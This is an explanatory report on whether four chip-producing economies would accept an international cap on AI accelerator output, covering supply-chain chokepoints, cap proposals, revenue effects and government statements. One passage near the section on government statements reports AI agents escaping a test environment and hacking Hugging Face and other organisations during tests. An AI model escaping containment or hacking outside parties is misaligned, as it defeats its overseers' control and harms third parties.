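# Would Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan Consent to a Cap on AI Chip Output?

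## What would an AI chip output cap ask of these four?

An output cap on AI chips is an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much computing power in them, the world makes in a given period. AI accelerators are chips designed to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. People who propose a cap want to slow AI development, in most cases because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. They target chips because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators and only a handful of firms can make them. Most of those firms are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so a cap would mainly restrict factories outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

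As of late November 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed a cap on AI chip output. The existing designs come from researchers and campaigners, who have worked out in some detail how a cap might operate but have said much less about why the producing states would accept one.

### From a Dutch machine to a finished accelerator

Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI accelerators but leaves the manufacturing to others. Production of its H100, a 2022 model that researchers still use as a unit of measurement, starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website,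 which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Some of the machine's parts come from other countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists lenses from Zeiss, in Germany, and lasers from Cymer, in California, among the components that a regulator would have to track.

A chip factory, or fab, also needs silicon discs called wafers, masks that carry the pattern, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the pattern forms. Japanese firms are leading suppliers of all three. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make wafers, Hoya makes the blanks that mask makers use, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresist. Japan's control over chip production is harder to estimate than ASML's, because several firms share these markets and fabs keep stocks.

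TSMC in Taiwan uses the machine and the materials to print the processor. It makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, and most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometre process, which perhaps two or three plants can run. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data. Three companies make HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Finally, an advanced packaging line joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS, has no alternative at comparable scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The finished H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2025.

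### Whose hand is on the tap?

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory and a slot on a packaging line, so yearly output cannot exceed whichever of these is scarcest. Let L, M and P be the numbers of accelerators that the available logic, memory and packaging would each allow. Then output is

Q = min(L, M, P).

Suppose the South Korean government gives its memory makers a quota, meaning a fixed share of a capped total, and no other government agrees to any limit. The figures below are invented and are in millions of accelerators a year.

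| Case | Logic (Taiwan) | Memory (South Korea + others) | Packaging (Taiwan) | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 9 | 9 |
| South Korean quota of 7.5 | 12 | 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| South Korean quota of 4 | 12 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Quota of 4, other memory makers double output | 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 | 8 |

A quota of 7.5 million would not reduce output, because packaging is already the tighter limit. A quota of 4 million would cut world output by a third. TSMC would sell six million processors instead of nine, and a third of its packaging lines would stand idle, even though Taiwan had not signed any agreement. ASML would probably lose orders too, since a customer with idle lines has less reason to buy machines for new ones. The South Korean firms would lose half their volume, but they could charge more because memory would be the scarce part, while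 TSMC could not raise its prices because it would have processors to spare. South Korea could therefore end up better off under its own quota than the states it did not consult.

Any government that controls an input without a ready substitute can lower world output by itself, while new capacity raises output only if it goes into the scarcest input, and only until another input becomes the limit. In the first row of the table, Taiwan could add packaging lines and raise output from nine million to ten million, at which point memory would limit it. Taiwan has the most control, since both the processor and the packaging pass through TSMC. South Korea's control depends on how fast Micron could expand, as the last row shows. A Dutch restriction would act more slowly. If ASML stopped shipping machines, fabs could keep using the ones they have, so the restriction would mostly limit growth unless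 ASML also withheld parts and servicing. A Japanese restriction on materials would start to reduce output once the fabs had used up their stocks, provided no other supplier could replace them. The United States could also limit what Nvidia may order, which would idle the same production lines in Taiwan and South Korea, at least until other chip designers used the spare capacity.

A cap could technically begin with one willing government, most obviously Taiwan's, but it would be unlikely to last without the others. Scarcity would raise chip prices and reward Samsung, which also makes processors, or any newcomer in Japan or the United States that could take over TSMC's lost business. The other producers' agreement matters mostly because it would stop them from replacing the lost output.

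### What the proposals ask for

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the campaign group PauseAI, propose the plainest version of a cap. In their paper, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. The producing countries or blocs would then allocate quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate them through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The paper gives the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of these producers. It does not list China, and it includes the Netherlands only as part of the EU. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography tools and design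 software. Inspectors would compare a tamper-proof record of each batch of wafers with the factory's shipments.

The paper's main models are OPEC, whose members coordinate oil production, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled substances based on projected legitimate need. Neither closely matches the position of the four governments. OPEC's members hold back oil largely to support its price, and they keep the gain. The DEA imposes its quotas on companies under US law. Under a chip cap, the four governments would hold back a profitable export to reduce a danger that they may not believe in and that other countries' AI companies would mostly be creating. A closer precedent for the problem of consent, also in the paper, is the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government paid farmers to grow less.

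The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless developers stop in time, takes a different approach. Its full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), mainly targets the use of chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would allow clusters larger than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. Chip production could continue as long as the treaty's inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to those facilities. Any fab that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. If monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible altogether, the notes on *If Anyone Builds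 It* give a ban on all new AI chips as the alternative, which would mean losing whatever good those chips would have done.

This is a looser kind of cap, since a fab that cooperated would have no number to stay under, but the fab could still lose a great deal of business. Customers buy many accelerators to train larger models, which the treaty would outlaw, though existing models could keep running. Nobody knows how much demand would survive. The draft would also treat the four countries unequally. It would presume approval for sales of chips between member states, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The reason given in the notes is that an AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a machine can keep making chips for many more, even after its owner has left the treaty. ASML and Japan's equipment makers would therefore face tighter rules than TSMC or SK Hynix.

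Three MIRI researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), describe a harsher measure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Under their "Chip Production Moratorium", the world would stop making new AI computing hardware. They write that one state might even impose this alone as a last resort. The advantage of a moratorium is that rivals could easily check it. The researchers rate the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down, through satellite images or electricity use, as ready, but they expect that inspecting a working fab to see that it stays under a maximum would still take significant effort. However, a shutdown would be the worst option for the host country, because the same production processes also make phone chips and a closed fab would make neither. To keep making phone chips, the country would have to accept continued inspections.

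These proposals differ in strength as well as in method, and a cap's cost depends mostly on its strength. A freeze would hold output at its present level, a cut would take it below that level, and a halt would end it. Even a freeze, which would leave current sales unchanged, would deprive firms of growth they have built factories to meet. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts, made in 2025, that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

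Under a freeze, the world's stock of chips would keep rising for a time. If output is Q a year and a chip lasts T years, the stock settles at Q × T. With the invented output of nine million a year and a life of five years, the stock would settle at 45 million. That is more than twice the current world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips given by Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI. A freeze may therefore be too weak for someone worried about AI, even though it is already expensive for a chipmaker. Under a halt, the stock would shrink as chips wore out.

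The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. A freeze on the number of accelerators lets total computing power rise with every faster model, while a freeze on total computing power lowers the number of accelerators allowed. If a new accelerator does twice the work of the old one, a ceiling equal to nine million old accelerators leaves room for only four and a half million new ones. By helping to make chips faster, TSMC's engineers would in effect reduce the number their company could produce.

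Production caps remain a minority idea even among people who want a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two, the Pause Button paper and MIRI's draft. The moratorium was not among the eight, and Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Pause Button paper. They judge that production could be halted if necessary, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers. But they state that they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. *If Anyone Builds It* also points to the concentration of suppliers when it calls stopping the production of new AI chips "simple". Having few suppliers makes them easier to monitor but does not necessarily make them easier to persuade, because a supplier that nobody can replace is in a good position to bargain.

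### A council of two

Scher and colleagues briefly address persuasion. They expect a coalition including the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones, because of the two countries' geopolitical weight and their lead in AI. Some governments would join once they understood the risks. Others might join for benefits such as security or access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If persuasion failed, the coalition could impose economic sanctions.

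This argument covers both consent and acquiescence. A government consents if it joins because it shares the fear or because the terms suit it, and acquiesces if it joins to escape sanctions. The two would look the same at signing, but the difference would show later, when a government had to decide how hard to look for a violation by its largest exporter, or whether to stay in after the pressure eased. An agreement meant to last for decades, as MIRI's is, needs more than acquiescence from the states that have the factories.

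The draft would make it hard for them to refuse. Under its first article, only member states may own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, where these could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If Taiwan or South Korea stayed out, it could not carry on as before, because the members would regard its fabs as a danger to be dealt with.

The four producers would at first have no vote on the treaty's central body, the Executive Council, which sets policy and appoints the head of the technical staff. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They could invite other states to take part in debates, and could admit more members later. Scher and colleagues mention states with specific leverage over AI development as candidates, which describes all four producers. But Washington and Beijing would decide whether any of them got a seat,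 and China's veto would matter a good deal to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The argument assumes that the United States and China both want to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will did not exist when they wrote in 2025. As of late 2026, the two governments have moved closer on some AI risks but not towards a slowdown. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and meant to keep it.

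The dialogue's agenda is modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other to serious incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump added that they would create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, in Polish). It is unclear whether officials held the formal session of the dialogue planned for that month.

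None of this concerns how many chips anyone makes, and Trump ruled out any such limit in a speech on the day of the meeting. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his preferred name for AI). News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as adding that his government would not allow it. Xi sounds more open to joint work, though his reported remarks are far from asking anyone to produce fewer chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency as reporting that he told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

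Washington and Beijing would also each have reasons to dislike a cap. A limit on TSMC's output would mostly affect American buyers, since US export controls already keep its best accelerators from reaching China. A limit that also covered Chinese fabs would keep China in its current position, which Bessent describes as probably many years behind. Beijing might accept a limit on TSMC, and Washington might accept one on Chinese fabs, but an agreement between them would presumably have to cover both.

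For now, American chip policy is about who gets the chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left unresolved. These controls can take a customer away from TSMC or SK Hynix, but they need not reduce the number of accelerators made as long as buyers elsewhere want more than the factories can supply.

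## How much income would each economy lose?

A cap introduced now would interrupt a boom. From July to September 2026, SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue. In November, South Korea's chip exports were worth more than all its goods exports had been a year earlier. It is hard to estimate how much of this income a cap would remove, because producers can raise the prices of scarce goods, and because a cap would affect companies that sell chips very differently from those that sell chipmaking machines.

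### Sales in the third quarter of 2026

| Company | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | $46.7 billion | 41% | High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, is 68% of revenue |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | 328% | HBM, server memory and data-centre storage |
| Samsung's chip division (South Korea) | 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) | 344% | Similar memory products, plus phone chips and contract manufacturing |
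| ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion | 55% | AI investment is the main reason customers want more machines |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about ¥940 billion | about 48% | Production machines, with AI servers as a driver of growth |
| Advantest (Japan) | ¥478 billion | 82% | Test equipment, mainly for AI chips and data-centre memory |

TSMC's 68 percent, the only percentage in the last column, is too broad to count as an AI share. It is the share of revenue from high-performance computing, taken from the company's accounts as reported in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That category runs from basic PC processors and games-console chips to the largest accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, which covered the same quarter of 2025, when the share was 57 percent. Multiplying each share by total revenue gives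 about $19 billion for the 2025 quarter and $32 billion for the 2026 quarter, so high-performance computing accounts for roughly 95 percent of TSMC's growth. Everything else, phones included, grew by about 5 percent. AI accelerators probably make up most of the increase, but TSMC's AI revenue is below $32 billion a quarter because the category includes other chips.

It is even harder to tell how much of the memory makers' revenue a cap would affect. SK Hynix (2026) credits its record quarter to server memory and storage drives as well as HBM, and gives no revenue figure for HBM alone. Samsung's division had revenue of 33.1 trillion won a year earlier (Samsung Electronics, 2025). The new figure, from *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026), also covers far more than HBM. Counting all memory sales would overstate what a cap could cost South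 Korea, but counting only the memory inside accelerators would understate it, because a data centre with fewer accelerators also needs less ordinary memory and fewer storage drives.

In the results ASML (2026) published in October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributes customers' rising forecasts primarily to their views on AI-related investment. ASML's growth rate in the table uses the year-earlier sales from dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Tokyo Electron's quarterly sales are its half-year sales, from dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026), minus its April–June sales, from dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron Q1 Net Income Rises* (2026). Advantest's quarterly figures come from finanzen.at's *Advantest veröffentlichte Zahlen zum vergangenen Quartal* (2026), and the link to AI comes from dpa-AFX's *Advantest Q1 Net Profit Surges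 On Robust AI-Related Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

Japan's materials makers, such as Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, sell to nearly every kind of fab, so AI accelerators are probably a modest part of their business.

### What the boom is worth to South Korea

In November 2026, chips made up 51.8 percent of South Korea's exports, or $63 billion out of $121.6 billion, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The share was about 28 percent a year earlier, according to Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc, một quốc gia vừa thu 63* (2026). This Vietnamese report notes that the ministry's data don't separate HBM from other chips or show how much of the rise came from higher prices. Over the first ten months of 2026, the share was 43 percent, according to WAM's *S. Korea's exports top US$1 tln for 1st time* (2026). Other exports rose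 35 percent in November, so South Korea would still have growing industries if chip exports stalled.

Export totals overstate the income at risk in one respect, because making chips requires imports. Exports added 1.1 percentage points to South Korea's growth in the third quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's economy posts surprise 1% growth in Q3 propelled by semiconductor exports*. 박 (2026) reports in *'반도체 훈풍'에 3분기 GDP 1.0% 깜짝 성장* that the contribution was only 0.1 points after subtracting imports. Crude oil and chipmaking machines led those imports. A freeze would make many of the machines unnecessary, so part of the loss would fall on the countries that build them.

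Growth figures are a better guide. South Korea's output was 3.4 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Semiconductors contributed about half of that growth, according to Lee Dong-won, head of the central bank's economic statistics department, in The Korea Times' *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast* (2026). By simple subtraction, the economy would have grown about 1.7 percent if the chip industry had not grown at all. This gives only a rough estimate of the loss from a freeze. Including all chips, such as those for phones and cars, inflates the estimate, while leaving out what chip companies and their workers spend elsewhere in the economy lowers it.

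South Korea's income has risen much faster than its output. Real gross domestic income, which measures what a country can buy with what it produces, rose 18.8 percent over the year, the most since 1977. Korea JoongAng Daily attributes the gap mainly to rising chip prices, together with cheaper imports such as oil. Most of the recent gain in income has therefore come from higher prices for the country's products rather than from higher output. A cap that kept chip prices high could slow South Korea's growth but leave much of this income intact. If prices fell as well, the country would lose far more income than output.

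Growth may soon come more from higher chip output and less from rising prices. The Bank of Korea now expects the economy to grow 4.1 percent in 2027, up from its previous forecast of 2.9 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *BOK lifts Korea growth outlook again* (2026). Lee expects chipmakers to produce more next year while prices rise more slowly, according to The Standard's *South Korea Q3 GDP beats forecasts as AI chip boom boosts exports*. A freeze would stop the growth that comes from higher output.

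Many South Koreans have yet to see much of the money from chips. Household spending fell slightly in the third quarter, and the central bank is counting on dividends and bonuses from the chip companies to revive it. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks. Agreeing to a cap would put some of these payments at risk, along with the tax the government collects on the chip companies' profits.

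A cap would also affect savers, including pension funds that hold Korean shares. When SK Hynix published its results in October, its shares rose 10.9 percent in a day and the Kospi, Korea's main share index, rose 6.6 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). But share prices are a poor measure of lost income. Even after that rise, SK Hynix traded at less than half its record price, according to cash.ch's *SK Hynix übertrifft Erwartungen*. Its shares had fallen that far without any cap, while its profits kept growing.

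This dependence could also count in favour of a cap. John Bromhead of Moody's Analytics warns in Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea's chip boom fuels forecast-beating third-quarter growth* (2026) that the concentration of growth in chips leaves South Korea exposed to a slowdown in AI spending. A finance minister who feared a crash might prefer an orderly freeze, which would at least stop companies from building unneeded factories. The minister would struggle to make that case while customers are asking for five-year contracts.

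### Fewer chips, higher prices

Suppose that governments cut the world's output of accelerators by a fifth and that customers want them as much as before. What happens to revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If e is the same at every price, and output goes from Q₀ to Q₁, revenue changes by the factor

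R₁ / R₀ = (Q₁ / Q₀)^(1 − 1/e).

The values of e in this illustration are assumptions. If e is 0.5, buyers are reluctant to do without chips, so cutting output by a fifth raises the price by 56 percent and revenue by 25 percent. If e is 2, buyers give up chips more easily, so the same cut raises the price by only 12 percent and lowers revenue by about 11 percent. If e is 1, revenue stays the same.

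Profits would change by a larger percentage than revenue, because a fab costs almost as much to run when it makes fewer chips. A company like SK Hynix, with costs of 20 for every 100 of revenue, makes a profit of 80. If its costs did not change, that profit would rise to 105 in the first case and fall to about 69 in the second.

The memory market of 2026 looks more like the first case. SK Hynix's average prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose by a percentage in the high twenties in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company's revenue rose 32 percent in the same quarter, so customers clearly did not buy much less. SK Hynix also says demand for HBM is twice what it can supply, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

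This evidence is weaker than it seems, because demand was growing quickly for other reasons and the figures do not show how buyers would react to price alone. Within a few years, buyers could train models that need fewer chips, keep old accelerators running or drop projects that are no longer profitable. Demand would then be more elastic, and a cap that raised revenue at first might lower it later. The formula is also unreliable for deep cuts. With e at 0.5, it implies that customers would spend a hundred times as much in total if output fell to one percent of today's level.

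The assumption that customers want the chips as much as before matters even more. It fits the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but not MIRI's draft treaty, which would reduce demand, so both sales and prices could fall. Because so much of South Korea's income growth has come from higher prices, it might lose more under the looser MIRI treaty than under a strict quota.

### Who would keep the higher price?

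Even if customers paid more in total, the producing countries might not receive the extra money. Most buyers of AI accelerators pay Nvidia, an American designer, which then pays TSMC for the processor and packaging. If TSMC's charge per chip stayed the same, a 20 percent cut in output would reduce its income from accelerators by 20 percent, while the revenue from finished chips could rise by 25 percent. Nvidia would then profit from a restriction that Taiwan had accepted. If all of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue is counted as AI, TSMC would lose about $6.4 billion a quarter, or 14 percent of its revenue.

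The losses would depend heavily on who held the quotas. If a treaty gave them to TSMC, chip designers such as Nvidia would have to compete for less production capacity, and TSMC could charge more. If the treaty instead limited what designers could order, the designers would hold the quotas and TSMC would have idle lines to fill, though its strong position would still give it some bargaining power.

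Scarcity has already made memory chips very profitable. SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80 percent. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports 58.7 percent for TSMC. But SK Hynix could not pass on every price increase, because it has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and prices under these move only within an agreed range. Higher memory prices also hurt Samsung's phone business, which buys memory. Samsung's mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter under what Mathur describes as cost pressures, a very small loss compared with the chip division's profit of 106.5 trillion won.

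### Why a freeze would hurt the toolmakers

ASML and Tokyo Electron have much less to gain from scarce chips than chipmakers do. A chipmaker earns money from everything its fabs produce, but it buys new machines mainly when it wants to produce more.

In a hypothetical industry with 100 units of capacity, if capacity grows by 25 percent a year and 5 percent of the machines wear out, chipmakers order 30 units' worth of machines. Under a freeze, they order only the 5 they need as replacements, so orders fall by five-sixths, although the fabs sell as many chips as before. In general, if capacity grows at a rate g and machines wear out at a rate r, a freeze removes g / (g + r) of orders. Halving the growth rate to 12.5 percent would reduce orders by about 42 percent.

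A cut would be worse for the toolmakers. If chipmakers had to reduce output by a fifth, they would have 20 units of spare capacity. With 5 wearing out each year, they could go about four years without buying a machine.

A freeze could leave TSMC with more cash. The company spent $13.8 billion, or 30 percent of its revenue, on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets in the third quarter. If it no longer needed to expand, it could keep much of that money, part of which would otherwise go to ASML and Tokyo Electron. Samsung, which expects to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip business in 2026, would save in the same way.

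ASML has some protection because it also earns money from servicing and upgrading machines it has already sold. This work brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, or 28 percent of sales. If a freeze on chips of every kind cut the other €8.4 billion by five-sixths, total sales would drop by about 60 percent. If only half of the demand for machines came from capped production lines, the drop would be about 30 percent. That is still severe for a company whose customers have started asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

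The real effect could be smaller, because a freeze on the number of accelerators would still let fabs switch to newer manufacturing processes, which often require new machines. It could also be larger, because part of ASML's income from existing machines comes from upgrades that let them process more wafers, and a fab with a fixed output would have less use for those. ASML would also have spent money preparing for growth that never came. It plans to raise its capacity to build its main types of machine by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering an increase at least as large for 2028.

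Tokyo Electron is exposed in much the same way. It expects sales of ¥3.7 trillion in the financial year to March 2027, 51 percent more than the year before. Advantest would lose orders for testers needed to handle extra chips, but it would still get some business under a freeze because more complicated chips can take longer to test. Japan's materials makers would fare better than either company because fabs use up wafers and photoresist as they work. Their sales would stay level under a freeze and fall roughly in line with output under a cut.

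### A freeze, a cut and a halt

The entries below combine the company figures with the two illustrations. They are estimates of direction and rough size, and they ignore any compensation.

| | Freeze at present output | 20% cut | Halt to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC keeps its present sales and spends less on expansion, but loses growth | TSMC loses up to 14% of revenue at unchanged prices, less if it can charge more | TSMC loses up to 68% of revenue, possibly more if whole fabs close |
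| South Korea | Memory makers keep present sales and probably high prices, but lose growth in volume | Income could rise if prices go up enough, or fall if demand weakens | HBM sales end, and prices of other memory probably fall |
| Netherlands | ASML loses most orders for AI-related machines | Few such orders for about four years | Such orders end, and servicing shrinks |
| Japan | Toolmakers lose orders; materials sales hold up | Toolmakers lose more; materials sales fall with output | Both lose their AI business |

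Under a freeze, Taiwan would mostly lose the growth that TSMC expects. The company forecasts revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026, at least $5.6 billion more than in the third, and it is building about 20 factories around the world. Under a halt, the loss would spread to phone chips if verification required TSMC to close advanced fabs altogether. TSMC earns 79 percent of its wafer revenue from processes labelled seven nanometres or smaller.

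South Korea would have another market that Taiwan lacks. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, so SK Hynix and Samsung could use some of their HBM capacity to make memory for phones and computers. Phone makers would probably welcome this, because expensive memory has been reducing their profits. But a halt would free a lot of capacity at once, just as data centres were buying less, and prices could fall quickly. The two companies would also have to reconsider a planned 800 trillion won chipmaking centre in the country's southwest, described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Samsung tiếp tục lập kỷ lục lợi nhuận nhờ làn sóng AI* (2026).

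The toolmakers would suffer most from the mildest cap, but their home economies, the Netherlands and Japan, have less at stake than South Korea and Taiwan. Dividing quarterly profits by population gives a crude comparison. The operating profits of SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division come to about $2,700 per person in South Korea, and TSMC's to nearly $1,200 per person in Taiwan. ASML's net profit is about €275 per person in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest together earn around ¥3,000 (about $20) per person in Japan. Many shareholders live abroad, so residents don't receive all of this money, and the figures leave out wages and suppliers' income. But the gaps are so wide that a better measure would be unlikely to put the Netherlands or Japan above the other two.

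South Korea's lead is recent. A year earlier, its two memory makers earned about a tenth as much from chips. If memory prices fell back, South Korea would stand to lose much less from a cap, and its government might be more willing to discuss one. Japan's low figure leaves out income the country hopes to earn later, including from Rapidus, a state-backed company trying to make leading-edge chips.

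### What investors expected in September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged his industry to develop its most advanced models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Most of the investors Bloomberg spoke to before markets reopened expected chip shares to dip briefly and then recover (*AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*, The Business Times). Contracts tied to SK Hynix fell by about 2.5 percent on Hyperliquid, an online platform where people can bet on share prices at weekends.

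Some thought slower development might even help. Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X said that the executives' agreement did not really change how much companies were spending on chips and power, and that it would extend the development timeline, giving companies longer to earn money from what they had already built. Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, reported from Taipei that chip industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising.

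The companies sounded just as confident the following month. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, saw no sign of AI demand slowing, SK Hynix predicted that memory would remain in short supply through 2030, and Samsung expected the shortage to worsen in 2027. All three have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they are also backing their forecasts with large investments.

Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, was less relaxed. If the biggest buyers began to pace their spending, for instance because AI companies were developing models more slowly, chipmakers "would feel it quickly", he said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026), Park Sang-hyun, an economist at iM Securities in Seoul, said either a sharp slowdown in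 AI investment or a much worse conflict between the United States and China over technology could badly shake South Korea's chip exports.

These views are compatible because they concern different events. Amodei asked for outside evaluators and slower development of frontier AI, which AI companies could adopt while still buying every available chip. Wong and Park described what would happen if chip purchases slowed. Share prices do not settle the question, because American chip shares had already fallen 14 percent since June as investors worried about the cost of AI and rising interest rates. None of the investors who spoke to Bloomberg discussed a limit on chip production. If they had expected one, they would have had more reason to sell ASML than TSMC.

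## What have the four governments said about AI risk and about slowing down?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed, but Trump called the idea "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

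Taiwan and South Korea responded to these calls within a week. Japan and the Netherlands set out their positions mainly in international statements on AI safety. None of the four appears to have publicly discussed a limit on chip production, so their statements about AI are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to one.

### Taiwan

On 17 September, reporters asked Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, whether slower AI development would reduce Taiwanese suppliers' profits and the government's tax revenue. The cabinet's spokesperson replied that AI was a global trend and that Taiwan would secure its key position in the industry, according to the United Daily News website (聯合新聞網, *全球掀AI放緩論 政院：算力即國力 續確保台灣關鍵地位*). She also repeated Premier Cho Jung-tai's slogan, "computing power is national power". An economy ministry official added that customers around the world still badly wanted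 AI infrastructure.

Taiwan's cabinet neither supported nor opposed a slowdown, which leaves Taiwan free to do either. It treated a slowdown as something that might affect demand for Taiwanese products and promised to keep watching the effect on profits, which suggests that it saw a slowdown as a commercial risk.

The spokesperson also said Taiwan took AI safety seriously and pointed to its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 14 January 2026. *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026) lists the law's seven principles as sustainable development and wellbeing, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency, fairness, and accountability. Ministries have two years to turn these into rules for AI models and for the industries that use them. A Taiwanese official who wanted a cap could appeal to human autonomy or safety, but the planned rules cover what people do with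 AI, not how many chips TSMC makes.

Meanwhile, the government is helping the chip industry grow. At a semiconductor trade show on 2 September, Cho promised to prepare land and factory sites, help with recruitment and financing, and keep the power supply steady, according to 三立新聞網's *政府全力挺AI產業！卓榮泰承諾：備好土地、能源 不會讓廠商欠東風* (2026). Even if a cap only froze output at its current level, some of these sites would not be needed.

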